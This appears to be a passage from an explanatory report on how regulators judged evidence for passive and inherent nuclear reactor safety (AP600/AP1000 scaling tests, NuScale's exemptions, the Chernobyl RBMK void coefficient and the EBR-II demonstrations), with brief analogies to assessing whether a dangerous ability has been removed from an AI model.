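This is why the NRC describes APEX as a quarter-height, half-time model. An hour of an accident at the plant corresponds to 30 minutes in the model. The model holds 1/192 of the plant's water, and its heaters must deliver a proportional amount of heat in half the time, so they need 1/96 of the plant's power, ignoring the effects of lower pressure.

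SPES-2 was as tall as the plant but had 1/395 of its volume, so events took the same time and the heaters needed 1/395 of the power. Its vessel was about 20 times narrower than the plant's, which gave it about 20 times as much wall for each litre of water. Early in a test, too much heat escaped through the walls, so the engineers turned up the heaters. Later, the hot metal gave heat back to the water and produced too much steam. The engineers had made the fourth-stage vents larger than scale so that this extra steam could escape.

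SPES-2 also had one pump in each loop where the AP600 has two, because engineers had converted it from a model of an older kind of reactor. No single facility could match the AP600 in every respect, so it helped to have several with different faults. If a computer program correctly predicts the behavior of both a tall, narrow model at high pressure and a short one at low pressure, its success is less likely to be due to a quirk in one of them.

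The argument from scale can still fail, because engineers match the ratios they think are important and may overlook others. To make these choices explicit, Westinghouse drew up tables of the physical processes it expected in each kind of accident and ranked each one as high, medium or low in importance. Tests had to cover the important ones. The NRC reviewed the tables for the AP600 and concluded that they included the important processes.

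Westinghouse applied for certification of the AP600 in June 1992. More than six years later, NRC staff concluded in the *Final Safety Evaluation Report Related to Certification of the AP600 Standard Design* (1998) that the design met the requirements for certification. NRC certified it in December 1999.

### Reusing the evidence for a larger reactor

The AP1000 produces about three-quarters more heat than the AP600. Westinghouse applied for its certification in March 2002 and argued that the new reactor was only an incremental change. The layout was the same, and Westinghouse had enlarged the tanks, pipes and valves to suit the extra power. The company said the AP600 tests and computer programs were therefore sufficient.

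NRC agreed that most of the AP600 tests could be reused for the AP1000. The AP1000's make-up tanks were wider and drained faster, but their important ratios stayed acceptably close to those in the original experiments. The first three stages of steam-release valves were the same size as the AP600's. The building was taller but had the same kind of air inlets, so the wind-tunnel results still applied. In a letter to Westinghouse, NRC also accepted that the one-eighth-scale containment test supported the heat-transfer formulas for both reactors. But it pointed out that a limitation it had found during the AP600 review also applied to the AP1000, so Westinghouse needed to choose appropriate conditions for its containment analysis.

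The exception concerned water that steam carries away. When the fourth-stage valves open, steam rushes from the top of the reactor through large pipes called hot legs and out into the building. It can take droplets and slugs of water with it, leaving less to cover the fuel. A mixture of steam and water also meets more resistance in the pipes than steam alone, so the reactor's pressure may fall more slowly and the large tank may start to drain later.

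More power means more steam, so this effect was likely to be stronger in the AP1000. Westinghouse raised its importance from medium to high in the hot legs during the later stages of an accident. NRC decided that APEX, as built for the AP600, could not provide adequate data on the effect and that the error was not on the safe side, so it asked Westinghouse for more tests. The doubt involved the fourth stage of valves, the stage Westinghouse had never tested separately.

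Engineers therefore rebuilt part of APEX in 2002:

| Part | Change for the AP1000 |
|---|---|
| Heater power | 67 percent more |
| Core make-up tanks | 25 percent more volume, with much less resistance in the pipes |
| Fourth-stage valves | 76 percent more flow area, with resistance cut to 28 percent of its old value |
| Residual-heat exchanger | 74 percent more flow capacity, with the same heat transfer area |
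| Plate above the core | New pattern of holes, to reproduce jets of steam near the hot legs |
| Steam generators | No change |

They left the model's steam generators unchanged, even though the AP1000's are much larger than the AP600's, because the model's were already bigger than the tests needed. The new plate was a small part, but it directly affected the question being tested, because Westinghouse had added 12 fuel assemblies at the edge of the AP1000's core. Some of them were just below the openings to the hot legs, where their steam could lift water straight into the pipes.

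Five tests in the rebuilt facility simulated accidents that the reactor must be able to survive, each with one fourth-stage valve out of action. Three involved a complete break in a pipe that injects emergency water, and two involved a two-inch hole in a pipe returning cooled water to the reactor. Westinghouse compared the results of two of the five tests with calculations from NOTRUMP, the program it used to analyse small breaks.

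NRC reports that the new data revealed deficiencies in the computer models, and that its review then included extra calculations to allow for them. *Evaluation of the Scaling of the APEX-1000 Test Facility to AP1000*, however, compared the test results with simulations of the full plant and concluded that NOTRUMP was applicable. The two conclusions can both be right if the program was good enough for its purpose once the extra calculations had covered its weaknesses. Either way, the AP600 data alone would not have shown where those weaknesses were.

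Most of the old evidence carried over. Westinghouse had to run new laboratory tests only where higher power could change the outcome in a way the original tests had not covered. A developer that removes a dangerous ability from a small AI model and then uses the same method on a larger one would need a similar way to decide which earlier results still apply.

### Beyond the accidents in the rules

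NRC also paid for eight tests of its own at the rebuilt APEX between June 2003 and July 2004. Each simulated conditions more severe than the accidents the AP1000 must be designed to withstand, with at least two parts of the passive safety system failing together. Some simulated a complete loss of power or an accident while the reactor was shut down. Westinghouse's programme had included no tests specifically for shutdown, because NRC had accepted that the tests for a reactor at power covered the same physical processes.

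The NRC found that steam carried a lot of water out through the fourth-stage valves. The AP1000 has four fourth-stage outlets, two on each hot leg, and only one hot leg connects to the pressuriser. Valve failures on the other hot leg delayed the flow from the large tank for longer than failures on the pressuriser side.

When both outlets on that side failed, the mixture of steam and water dropped low enough in some of the simulated breaks to uncover part of the core. Westinghouse only had to show that the plant could cope with a single failure, so this did not count against the design in the ordinary sense. In most of the eight tests, the core stayed covered well enough not to heat up. But the results gave the NRC an idea of how much margin the passive cooling had and which valves it depended on most.

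## Which rules were relaxed for passive reactors, and on what terms?

A conventional nuclear plant has emergency diesel generators to run its cooling pumps if the grid fails. They are "safety-related", meaning the plant's accident analysis relies on them, so they must meet strict standards for quality, testing and earthquake resistance. The AP600 and AP1000 have diesel generators too, but they are not safety-related. Batteries power many of the valves that start the passive systems, which then run without pumps.

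This was a large concession, but NRC did not let Westinghouse treat the diesels as ordinary commercial equipment.

### Lighter duties for backup systems

The NRC's staff settled their approach while Westinghouse was still testing the AP600. Taylor (1994) proposed it to the agency's Commissioners in *Policy and Technical Issues Associated with the Regulatory Treatment of Non-Safety Systems*, and Hoyle (1994) recorded in *SECY-94-084* that all the Commissioners agreed.

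NRC's *Regulatory Treatment of Non-Safety Systems* explains the reasoning and applies it to the AP1000. Testing had reduced but not eliminated NRC's doubts about the weak forces that drive passive systems. For example, a check valve might stick if the pressure difference across it is too small to push it open. NRC therefore wanted some of the active systems to be available as backups.

To find out which non-safety systems mattered, Westinghouse repeated its risk assessment assuming that all of those that would respond to an accident would fail, so that only safety-related equipment could help. It then compared the results with two NRC goals: core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, and a large radioactive release less than once in a million years.

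On this assumption the AP1000 missed the second goal. It met both only when Westinghouse also counted operators using the manual controls of the diverse actuation system, a separate system that can start the passive cooling equipment if the main protection system fails. These controls therefore became part of the plant's technical specifications, which are binding limits on how it may operate.

An assessor could test a claim about an AI model in a similar way, by assuming that refusal training and output filters have failed and asking whether the model's lack of the dangerous ability is enough to keep the risk acceptable.

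Westinghouse identified other backups for different reasons. The pumps that normally cool the reactor after shutdown, and the diesels that can power them, provide some margin in case valves or natural circulation perform worse than expected. Igniters burn off hydrogen before enough builds up to damage the containment building.

The passive systems must work for the first 72 hours of an accident without operators or non-safety power. After that, operators may use small extra diesels, a pump and fans to top up the cooling water, run instruments and ventilate the control room. The equipment and supplies must already be on site and protected from earthquakes and storms. Operators may count on deliveries, such as more diesel fuel, only after seven days.

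Most of these backups come under availability controls, which set out what must work, how often staff must test it and how soon they must repair it. But the plant doesn't have to shut down if staff miss a repair deadline. The manual controls come under the stricter technical specifications because the plant needed them to meet a safety goal.

### NuScale's exemptions

NuScale, an American company, asked for more relief than Westinghouse did. Its small reactor grew out of a design from Oregon State University, which also hosted the APEX tests. Each reactor, or module, produces 50 megawatts of electricity and has its own steel containment vessel. Up to 12 modules sit partly submerged in a shared pool.

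Water circulates naturally through the reactor even in normal operation. If the reactor needs emergency cooling, valves open and let steam into the containment vessel. The steam condenses on the vessel's cold walls, and the water returns to the reactor through other valves.

NRC certified the design in January 2023. According to its *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023), the agency granted all 17 of the company's exemption requests. The table shows four. "GDC" stands for General Design Criterion, one of a numbered set of basic requirements for reactors.

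| Normal rule | NuScale's argument | Evidence | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plant must have on-site and off-site electricity for important safety functions (GDC 17) | No safety-related function needs electricity | A method for classifying electrical systems, which NRC approved in 2017 | The design must stay within the limits of that approval |
| Control systems must reliably control the chain reaction after an accident, with margin for a stuck control rod (GDC 27) | The reactor might restart, but passive cooling could remove the heat | NuScale's analysis, which NRC checked independently | The fuel cladding must stay intact in the accidents the design covers |
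| A licensed operator must be at the controls for each fuelled reactor | Six licensed operators can run up to 12 modules | A technical justification for the smaller crew | Plants must follow a replacement staffing table |
| The plant must be able to test the whole containment for leaks (GDC 52) | Staff can inspect the entire vessel, inside and out | A water-pressure test before service, with no visible leaks allowed | Local leak tests at each refuelling, plus regular inspections |

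The electricity exemption is the most straightforward. GDC 17 is meant to ensure that a plant has enough power for its safety functions. If none of those functions needs power, the plant already achieves that purpose. Unlike the AP1000, NuScale therefore doesn't need safety-grade batteries, but it had to show that its safety systems could work without safety-grade power.

NuScale asked for an exemption from GDC 27 after finding that its design did not meet the rule. Operators or automatic systems stop the chain reaction by inserting control rods, which absorb neutrons. Near the end of a fuel cycle, the chain reaction in NuScale's reactor could start again if one rod stayed out.

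Passive cooling could contribute to the problem. NuScale explained in slides published by the NRC that its passive systems could cool the water quickly, and colder water makes the chain reaction stronger. Xenon, which absorbs neutrons, also decays after shutdown.

NuScale calculated that the reactor would settle below 10 percent of full power, or less than 16 megawatts of heat. Its passive cooling could remove that heat and keep the fuel within its design limits. NuScale also argued that the combination of conditions needed for this to happen was unlikely. NRC granted relief because it accepted that the consequences would be tolerable, even though the hazard remained. However, NuScale had not analysed a restart with damaged fuel, so NRC relied on the cladding staying intact.

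The NRC replaced the usual staffing rule with a different one. The usual staffing table covers at most two reactors run from a single control room, so it could not have applied unchanged to 12 modules. The leak-test exemption depends mainly on NuScale's containment being a steel pressure vessel that workers can examine completely, and has little to do with passive cooling.

The least convincing relief, which falls outside the 17 exemptions, concerns NuScale's emergency cooling system. The system depends on five main valves, each with a smaller valve that keeps it from opening while the reactor is at high pressure. A main valve that opened too soon could damage the fuel. Under the single-failure criterion, analysts normally assume that one active part fails during an accident. NuScale did not assume that one of the smaller valves would fail to close, although no reactor had used this valve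 arrangement before.

In 2019 the Commissioners told NRC's staff to review the design without assuming valve failure, citing the agency's overall goals for core damage and large releases. NuScale modified the valves during its demonstration tests, and NRC certified the design before NuScale had finished qualifying them. The valves must pass further qualification tests before anyone installs them in a plant.

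That decision suggests that NRC did not always require a complete demonstration before granting relief. For most of the exemptions in the table, though, NRC considered the rule's purpose and accepted evidence that NuScale could achieve it another way. GDC 27 was the main departure from this pattern. The design could not reliably prevent what the rule was meant to prevent, so NuScale had to show that the consequences would be mild.

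### Boron in the wrong place

Another problem emerged late in the review. The boron in the reactor's cooling water helps control the chain reaction. When the water boils, most of the boron stays behind, so the steam condenses into water with almost no boron. During long periods of passive cooling, that water can collect outside the core.

Suppose 50 tonnes of water contain 50 kg of boron, or 1,000 parts per million. If 10 tonnes boil away and condense elsewhere, nearly all the boron remains in the other 40 tonnes, at about 1,250 parts per million. The average for the whole system is still 1,000, but if the 10 tonnes of nearly boron-free water suddenly flow into the core, the chain reaction could restart.

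The cooling process itself could create the hazard even if all the valves worked and the water kept removing heat. A test that measured only temperatures and flow would not reveal the hazard.

NRC's advisory committee, a panel of independent experts, said in 2020 that it could not reach a final conclusion on NuScale's safety until the company resolved the issue. Nieh (2020) replied in *NuScale Area of Focus* that NRC staff acknowledged this view. NuScale had applied for certification at the end of 2016 but did not write an internal report on the problem until February 2020, after committee meetings had raised it. According to NRC, the company blamed this partly on deficiencies in how it followed up its own ranking of important physical processes.

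Such rankings, which Westinghouse had also used for the AP600, help only if engineers act on what they have listed.

NuScale changed its emergency cooling system in response. But Shanlai Lu, an NRC staff member, formally disagreed with his colleagues' approval of the changes. He set out his evidence in *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation Boron Dilution Events* (2020), which he described as his personal view.

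The NRC ultimately concluded that, early and midway through a fuel cycle, the reactor would stay shut down without operator action. The GDC 27 exemption covered a possible restart near the end of the cycle. The NRC also judged that operators were unlikely to damage the core by mishandling unevenly distributed boron. The evidence for passive cooling did not cover that judgement, which concerned what people might do once they intervened.

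### Steam generators that NRC left unresolved

NuScale's steam generators also posed a problem that NRC did not resolve when it certified the design. In operating pressurised water reactors, hot reactor water flows through the steam-generator tubes, but in NuScale's design it flows around them while a separate supply of water boils inside. Boiling in a long tube can cause density wave oscillations, in which the flow surges and can even reverse.

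NuScale put a flow restrictor at the inlet of each tube. In an early version of its application, the company stated that the restrictor "precludes density wave oscillations". In the next version, the company claimed only that the restrictor would reduce them to acceptable limits, and in a later one, that it would reduce the potential for them. NRC had relied on the earlier wording before it noticed the inconsistencies.

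The evidence did not support the stronger claim. NuScale had tested the restrictors with water flowing forward, but not with oscillating or reversed flow, and it had not validated its computer program for predicting the oscillations. A broken restrictor could damage several tubes, disrupt natural circulation and interfere with both passive cooling systems. NuScale's accident analysis did not cover this.

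NRC certified the rest of the design and required any company that applied to build a plant to deal with the steam generator problem. It also left applicants to deal with the shielding around large pipes and possible leaks from a system that monitors gas after an accident. NRC reasoned that each issue was narrow enough to settle later. This seems generous for the steam generators, because NRC itself had described how a broken restrictor could affect passive cooling.

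### What changed in the 77-megawatt design

NuScale later developed a more powerful version, the US460, which produces 77 megawatts of electricity per module. The NRC's staff granted it a standard design approval on 29 May 2025 (NRC, 2025), whereas a certification comes from the Commission. A company that wants to use the design still has to apply for permission to build and operate a plant.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale US460 Small Modular Reactor* (2025) describes how NuScale dealt with the earlier problems. The company added holes and slots to the riser, the channel above the core, so that boron would mix more evenly. It also placed baskets of boron in the containment vessel. After the emergency valves open, this boron dissolves in the water returning to the core.

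With these changes, NuScale no longer needed the GDC 27 exemption. In its calculations, the reactor stayed shut down during passive cooling, though the smallest margin was narrow. The committee accepted the result because NuScale had made cautious assumptions and NRC's staff had checked the mixing with their own simulations. But it recommended that NuScale quantify how cautious its assumptions were, and said the operator should demonstrate enough margin for each new load of fuel.

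Oscillations may still occur in NuScale's steam generators during startup and at low power, slowly wearing the tubes. NuScale had claimed that a design feature prevented them, but it now relies partly on administrative controls. The operator has to track how long the reactor spends in conditions that favour oscillations, keep the total time below a limit and inspect the tubes. The first module will provide a further check on whether this works.

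NuScale solved the problem with the gas-monitoring system more directly, by installing a device that recombines hydrogen and oxygen without power. The device keeps oxygen below 4 percent, too little for the gas to burn, so NuScale could request a new exemption from having to monitor the gas after an accident. The company also completed tests of the emergency cooling valves, which settled the committee's remaining concerns about whether the valves would open when needed.

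### How an emergency zone can shrink to the fence

US nuclear plants normally have an emergency planning zone with a radius of about 10 miles, in which authorities prepare to protect people from a radioactive plume, for example by evacuating them. In 2023, the NRC adopted an alternative for small and novel reactors that bases the size of the zone on the dose people could receive (section 50.160 of its rules and related provisions).

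The zone is the area where someone could receive more than 10 millisieverts of radiation in the 96 hours after a release and where people would need prompt protective measures planned in advance. To set the zone, the company must consider how likely different accidents are, what they would release and when, and how the weather would spread it. If the zone stays within the plant's fence, NRC doesn't require dedicated emergency plans for people outside.

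A simplified example shows what a company would have to demonstrate. Suppose that an accident at a large reactor would expose someone 1 kilometre away to 640 millisieverts over 96 hours, and that the dose falls in proportion to distance raised to the power of 1.5. At 16 kilometres, or about 10 miles, the dose would be:

640 ÷ 16^1.5 = 640 ÷ 64 = 10 millisieverts

The zone would therefore extend 16 kilometres. Now suppose that a reactor with one-sixteenth of the power released the same share of its radioactive material. The dose at 1 kilometre would be 40 millisieverts, and it would fall to 10 at about 2.5 kilometres. A smaller reactor would need a much smaller zone, but the zone would still extend well beyond a fence 250 metres away, where the dose would be:

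40 ÷ 0.25^1.5 = 320 millisieverts

To shrink the zone to the fence, the company would have to show that the reactor would release no more than 1/32 of that share. The advisory committee gives several reasons to expect a smaller release from the US460. Water should still cover the core in the accidents the design has to survive, so the fuel is less likely to fail. If the core did melt, the pool would trap some of the radioactive material.

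NuScale developed its own method for setting the emergency planning zone. NRC's staff and the advisory committee both accepted it, but only for NuScale's design. NuScale claims, as reported in Nuclear Engineering International, that the method gives the public the same protection as the existing 10-mile zones. Some NuScale plants could have a zone no larger than their site, though the method doesn't guarantee this.

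Here relief clearly depends on the consequences of a release. A small reactor with pumps could qualify if it kept the dose low enough, and passive cooling would not guarantee that a reactor qualified. But the result is only as reliable as the estimate of the release. In the simplified example, if the actual release were ten times the largest that would let the zone stop at the fence, people up to about 1.2 kilometres away would receive more than 10 millisieverts, and nobody would have prepared a dedicated plan for them.

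### What critics said

Edwin Lyman, director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, was uneasy about NuScale's reliance on passive features when the company's first design passed its safety review in 2020. He also told Utility Dive that NuScale planned to sell a different design from the one NRC had reviewed. That objection became much weaker when NRC reviewed and approved the 77-megawatt version. His concern about passive features is harder to dismiss, since the boron and steam-generator problems both arose from how water and steam behave in a passively cooled reactor.

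Another dispute involved the reactor building, which contains the pool that cools all the modules. In 2020, a senior structural engineer at the NRC warned that the agency had not properly established whether the building could withstand a strong earthquake. The Union of Concerned Scientists supported the engineer's call for stronger standards in April 2022.

An NRC panel examined the engineer's concerns and found the design acceptable for certification. The engineer appealed, and the NRC's executive director told staff to document their evaluation of one disputed method, which averaged forces across parts of the structure. In May 2022 the staff concluded that the method was realistic and that neither the approval nor the review guidance had to change. The NRC repeated this conclusion when it certified the design. The reply addressed the engineer's technical point, but it came from the same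 agency that had approved the design.

### Passive and inherent features under Part 53

The NRC has since added Part 53, new licensing rules for commercial reactors. According to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*, Part 53 took effect on 29 April 2026. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes it as optional and less prescriptive than the older rules, which remain available. Companies that choose Part 53 may therefore need fewer exemptions from rules written for conventional reactors.

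The NRC's *10 CFR Part 53* defines "design features" to include active equipment, passive equipment and inherent characteristics, as long as they help to limit radiation doses or to prevent or mitigate accidents. Unlike the British regulator's principles, the definition does not rank the three.

Part 53 also has a category for equipment that is "non-safety-related but safety-significant". A plant needs this equipment for defence in depth or to perform functions important to risk, and it warrants special requirements. This resembles the arrangement the NRC made for the AP1000's diesels and pumps, but it is now part of a general set of rules.

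NRC defines defence in depth as having at least two independent layers, so that a plant does not depend entirely on any one of them, "no matter how robust". NRC says the layers compensate for uncertainty, which would include the possibility that a designer is wrong to think a hazard has been eliminated. It lists emergency response measures as one of the layers, so a company that wants a planning zone no larger than its site would probably have to rely more on the others.

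## Can an inherent safety property reverse?

The designers of the RBMK, a Soviet power reactor, calculated that if a large pipe burst and the cooling water boiled away, the chain reaction would stop on its own. They therefore did not consider how to shut the reactor down after a leak. Later calculations, beginning in 1980, showed that losing the water would instead make the power surge. An RBMK exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986.

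A Soviet commission described this error in a 1991 report, which the IAEA reprinted in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). Engineers usually call the IAEA document INSAG-7, after the agency's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group. In it, the group corrected INSAG-1, its 1986 account of the accident.

### How a chain reaction responds to heat

A chain reaction holds steady when each fission causes, on average, one more. Reactivity measures how far a reactor is from that balance. Power rises when reactivity is above zero and falls when it is below.

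Operators change the reactivity by moving control rods, but it also changes by itself. Power heats the fuel, the coolant and the surrounding structure, which affects how many neutrons go on to split atoms. Engineers call this reactivity feedback. When power rises, negative feedback lowers the reactivity and the power settles, while positive feedback raises the reactivity and the power rises further.

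In a reactor cooled by boiling water, engineers call the steam bubbles "voids". The void coefficient is the change in reactivity when steam takes up one more percentage point of the coolant's volume. The power coefficient is the total change caused by one extra megawatt of power, with every effect included. For a small, sudden change:

change in reactivity = (void coefficient × extra steam) + (fuel coefficient × rise in fuel temperature) + other effects

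In the RBMK, the fuel coefficient was negative, while the void coefficient could be positive or negative. The power coefficient could therefore switch from negative to positive without any part of the reactor breaking.

Engineers often express reactivity in units of β, the share of fission neutrons that emerge after a delay. In the RBMK, β was about half a percent. If the reactivity stays well below β, the chain reaction depends on these delayed neutrons and grows slowly enough to control. Above β it can grow without them, and the power may multiply many times within a second.

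### Why boiling raised the reactivity

Fission releases fast neutrons, which split uranium more readily once a material called a moderator has slowed them down. In most reactors cooled by ordinary water, the water is also the moderator. If it boils away, fewer neutrons slow down and the chain reaction weakens.

The RBMK used graphite blocks as its moderator. The water removed heat, but its main effect on the neutrons was to absorb them. The graphite stayed in place when the water boiled. World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986* explains that as more water turned to steam, neutrons that denser water would have absorbed caused more fission.

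In a new RBMK core, which had about 240 additional absorbers to restrain the fresh fuel, boiling lowered the reactivity. Operators removed the absorbers as the fuel burned up. The water then accounted for a larger share of the neutrons lost, so boiling it away did more to raise the reactivity. Plutonium also built up in the fuel, which moved the void coefficient further in the positive direction.

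The Soviet commission cites measurements from three reactors. The table gives the void coefficient in β, scaled up to a change from all water to all steam.

| Reactor | Early in its life | After burn-up |
|---|---|---|
| Leningrad 1 | −0.22 (211 additional absorbers) | +5.1 (32 absorbers) |
| Chernobyl 1 | −0.16 (215 absorbers) | +4.9 (39 absorbers) |
| Chernobyl 2 | −0.38 (179 absorbers) | +5.3 (40 absorbers) |

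Engineers had been taking such measurements since 1973, yet the design documents still gave a negative void coefficient. The designers had accepted high burn-up because it made the fuel more economical. In 1976 the Soviet authorities decided to switch to slightly richer fuel to make the reactor more stable, but with enough burn-up the coefficient again approached +5β. Chernobyl's Unit 4 had reached a similar burn-up by April 1986, and only one additional absorber remained in its core.

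### How the balance changed at low power

INSAG states that the RBMK's power coefficient stayed negative in normal operation because the effect of hotter fuel outweighed that of the extra steam. According to the commission's figures, however, an extra 100 MW would have removed 0.04β of reactivity with fresh fuel but added 0.006β with heavily burned fuel. These measurements all came from reactors running above half power, so the RBMK may have had little margin even in that range. The commission found no measurements or calculations of the void coefficient at lower power.

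A short sum shows why low power was worse. The IAEA document lists a void coefficient for Unit 4 of about +0.04β per percentage point of steam, and a fuel coefficient of about −0.0024β per degree. Suppose that a small rise in power heats the fuel by 25°C and adds 1 percentage point of steam:

(0.04 × 1) − (0.0024 × 25) = 0.04 − 0.06 = −0.02β

The reactivity falls, and the power settles. At low power, the coolant contains very little steam. If it is also close to boiling, a little extra heat can produce a large volume of bubbles. Suppose the fuel warms by the same 25°C but the steam increases by 4 percentage points:

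(0.04 × 4) − (0.0024 × 25) = 0.16 − 0.06 = +0.10β

In the second calculation, the power keeps rising. The temperatures and steam volumes are invented, but the two coefficients are the reactor's actual values and are the same in both calculations.

In practice the void coefficient could change too. Withdrawing control rods affected it in much the same way as removing the additional absorbers. With a coefficient of +0.05β per point, the top of the range for a core in normal refuelling, the second sum would be +0.14β. INSAG concluded that the coefficient rose during the accident until it overwhelmed the other effects.

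### The test at Chernobyl

Engineers at Unit 4 wanted to find out whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps during a blackout. They planned to run the test at about 700 MW of heat, roughly a fifth of full power. But the grid controller asked them to postpone it, and the reactor ran at half power for about 11 hours. Soon after midnight on 26 April, the power fell to about 30 MW for reasons that remain unclear.

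The operators could raise the reactor's power only to 200 MW, because neutron-absorbing xenon had built up in the core. To compensate, they withdrew most of the control rods. The plant's rules required remaining control equivalent to at least 15 rods. Calculations after the accident gave a figure of between 6 and 8 just before the test. All eight main pumps were running, and the water entered the core only about 3°C below its boiling point.

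At 01:23:04 the operators cut off steam to the turbine, and the four pumps it powered began to slow. INSAG thought that the reduced flow produced more steam and so contributed to the accident. Anatoly Dyatlov, a former deputy chief engineer at the plant, disagreed in Nuclear Engineering International. He argued that the flow had fallen by only 10 percent in 36 seconds and that the automatic regulator had compensated without any rise in power. The Soviet commission also found no rise during those 36 seconds, after which somebody pressed the emergency shutdown button.

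### When the shutdown rods added reactivity

The button sent the control rods down into the core. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part, to keep water out of the space the rod left when operators raised it. When a rod was fully out, this graphite sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed out the water below it. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so reactivity rose in the bottom of the core.

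Whether the shutdown system worked therefore depended on where the rods started. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in. According to calculations that the commission cites, with about 30 equivalent rods in the core, the system quickly produced a large drop in reactivity. With 15, it removed less than 1β in the first six seconds. With 7, it added reactivity for the first eight seconds.

At Unit 4, the power shifted to the lower part of the core. In one calculation, total power increased about thirtyfold within seconds. Overheated fuel burst some of the channels that held it, the water flashed to steam, and the positive void effect spread the surge across the reactor.

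Engineers had discovered the problem with the rods in 1983, when they started up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. The chief designer told the other plants that he intended to stop operators from withdrawing the rods completely, but nobody imposed the restriction. INSAG attributes this to a widespread belief that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never arise, and says that they arose at Chernobyl "in almost every detail".

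### What INSAG corrected

Soviet officials did not mention the rod problem in their 1986 account of the accident, and INSAG-1 largely adopted their explanation. The table compares the two reports.

| Subject | INSAG-1 (1986) | INSAG-7 (1992) |
|---|---|---|
| Running below 700 MW | The rules forbade it | No rule forbade it, though one should have |
| Automatic shutdown when both turbines stop, which operators had blocked | It would have saved the reactor | It might have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier |
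| Emergency core cooling, which operators had switched off | A violation | Allowed with the chief engineer's approval, and irrelevant to how the accident began |
| Too few rods in the core | A violation | A violation that mattered because it raised the void coefficient and made the shutdown system dangerous |
| Main emphasis | The operators' violations | Faults in the design and in the regulation of safety, as well as the operators' actions |

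The operators had changed the test procedure on the spot when they could not reach the planned power, and INSAG still considered their critical actions "most ill judged". But most of them could not have known what those actions would do. They thought the minimum number of rods was there to help them keep the power evenly distributed.

INSAG also declined to say for certain what started the surge. The slowing pumps, a burst fuel channel or the rods could each have set off an accident in a reactor in that state. It seems right to assess the design against all of these possible triggers, because fixing only the actual one would have left the reactor exposed to the others.

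Soviet engineers told INSAG that they had since addressed several of these weaknesses. They had added up to 90 absorbers to each core, begun using more highly enriched fuel and replaced the control rods with a design that left no water column beneath them. Operators now had to keep the reactor above 700 MW in steady operation. *Post-Chernobyl changes* (Bastien, 2000) mentions using less graphite as another way to reduce the void coefficient.

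The engineers had also fitted a fast shutdown system that could remove more than 2β of reactivity in under 2.5 seconds. They had sized it to outweigh the effect of losing all the cooling water, which implies that this loss would now add less than 2β. Before the changes, it would have added 4 to 5β in a core with normally burned fuel. The void effect had therefore shrunk but could still be positive. INSAG warned that operators would lose the benefit of the richer fuel if they used it to extend burn-up.

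### The opposite result in Idaho

On 3 April 1986, three weeks before the Chernobyl explosion, engineers in Idaho deliberately cut off the cooling of Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) while it was running at full power. The reactor produced up to 62.5 MW of heat. It had metal fuel, and its core sat in a large pool of liquid sodium. Planchon, Golden and colleagues (1987) report in *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* that the reactor shut itself down twice that day without control rods and without damage.

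In the first test, the operators switched off the pumps that moved sodium through the core. The sodium there became hotter, the metal parts expanded and more neutrons escaped. The chain reaction died down, and the core temperature peaked after about 90 seconds before falling.

The team had predicted that the hottest fuel cladding might reach 802°C, allowing for uncertainty. This was above the usual limit of 715°C, so they had first heated fuel in a furnace and in the reactor to learn how long it could last. Planchon and colleagues graph the measured sodium temperatures without listing the peak, but the readings agreed well with the team's central prediction.

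In the second test, the operators stopped the flow in the loop that carried heat from the pool to the steam generator. The pool warmed up, so hotter sodium entered the core and lowered the reactivity by about 0.0072β per degree. (Planchon and colleagues print 0.0022, but this appears to be a conversion error, as their Fahrenheit figure is 0.004.) As the power fell, the fuel cooled towards the temperature of the sodium, which restored 0.30β in all. The power reached zero once the two effects balanced:

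0.30 ÷ 0.0072 ≈ 42°C

The reactor had shut down by the time the incoming sodium had warmed by about 42°C. The temperature near the top of the core stayed at or below its full-power value, then fell.

*Demonstration of passive safety features in EBR-II* attributes this result mainly to the metal fuel, which conducts heat well and so runs only a little hotter than the sodium around it. Oxide fuel runs hotter and restores more reactivity as it cools. If it restored 1.5β, for example, and nothing else changed, the sodium would have to warm by about 208°C before the power reached zero.

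The team also modified the pump controls so that the pumps took about 95 seconds to stop, since a sudden stop at high power would have required an emergency shutdown. To keep a control rod from moving out by accident and overwhelming the feedback, they cut the power to the rod drives but kept the rods' emergency insertion working. They added a special temperature trip for the loss-of-flow tests.

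Planchon and colleagues concluded that a sodium-cooled reactor can be made "inherently safe for severe undercooling accidents". The tests did not show inherent safety under the IAEA's stricter definition, in which no failure can bring the hazard back. They are good evidence for a narrower claim about one small reactor with metal fuel and two ways of losing its cooling. The team's calculations suggested that larger reactors with metal fuel would behave similarly.

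### Testing at the edges

In both reactors the feedback depended on conditions, so any claim about it has to state the range of conditions in which it is meant to hold, called an operating envelope. For EBR-II, the envelope would specify metal fuel, pumps that take long enough to stop, and rods that cannot move out. For the RBMK, it would have needed to specify a minimum power, a minimum number of inserted rods, a limit on burn-up, and water that entered the core well below boiling.

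Soviet safety rules advised designers to avoid a positive power coefficient in any operating condition. If they could not, they had to prove that the reactor would still be safe in steady operation, during power changes and in emergencies. The commission found no such proof for the RBMK.

An assessor would learn most from tests near the operating limits, where several unfavourable conditions coincide. Unit 4's average behaviour in ordinary operation would have been a poor guide to its behaviour at 6 percent power, and ordinary use of an AI model might likewise not reveal an ability that returns only in unusual conditions. Such tests can start under safer conditions. EBR-II's engineers ran their first loss-of-flow tests in May 1985 at about 17 percent power, then worked up to full power, comparing the results with their predictions each time. They also varied the flow by up to 30 percent to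 measure the feedback directly, and found that the reactor's response to these small disturbances reliably predicted the full-power results.

Someone also has to keep the reactor within its safe operating range, and at Chernobyl that was the operators' job. The computer that calculated how many rods remained was about 50 metres from their controls and took 10 to 15 minutes to do it. The automatic protection system did not respond to this number. In effect, the feedback stayed safe only while the operators followed a rule whose purpose nobody had explained to them.

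## How is a dangerous ability kept out of an AI model?

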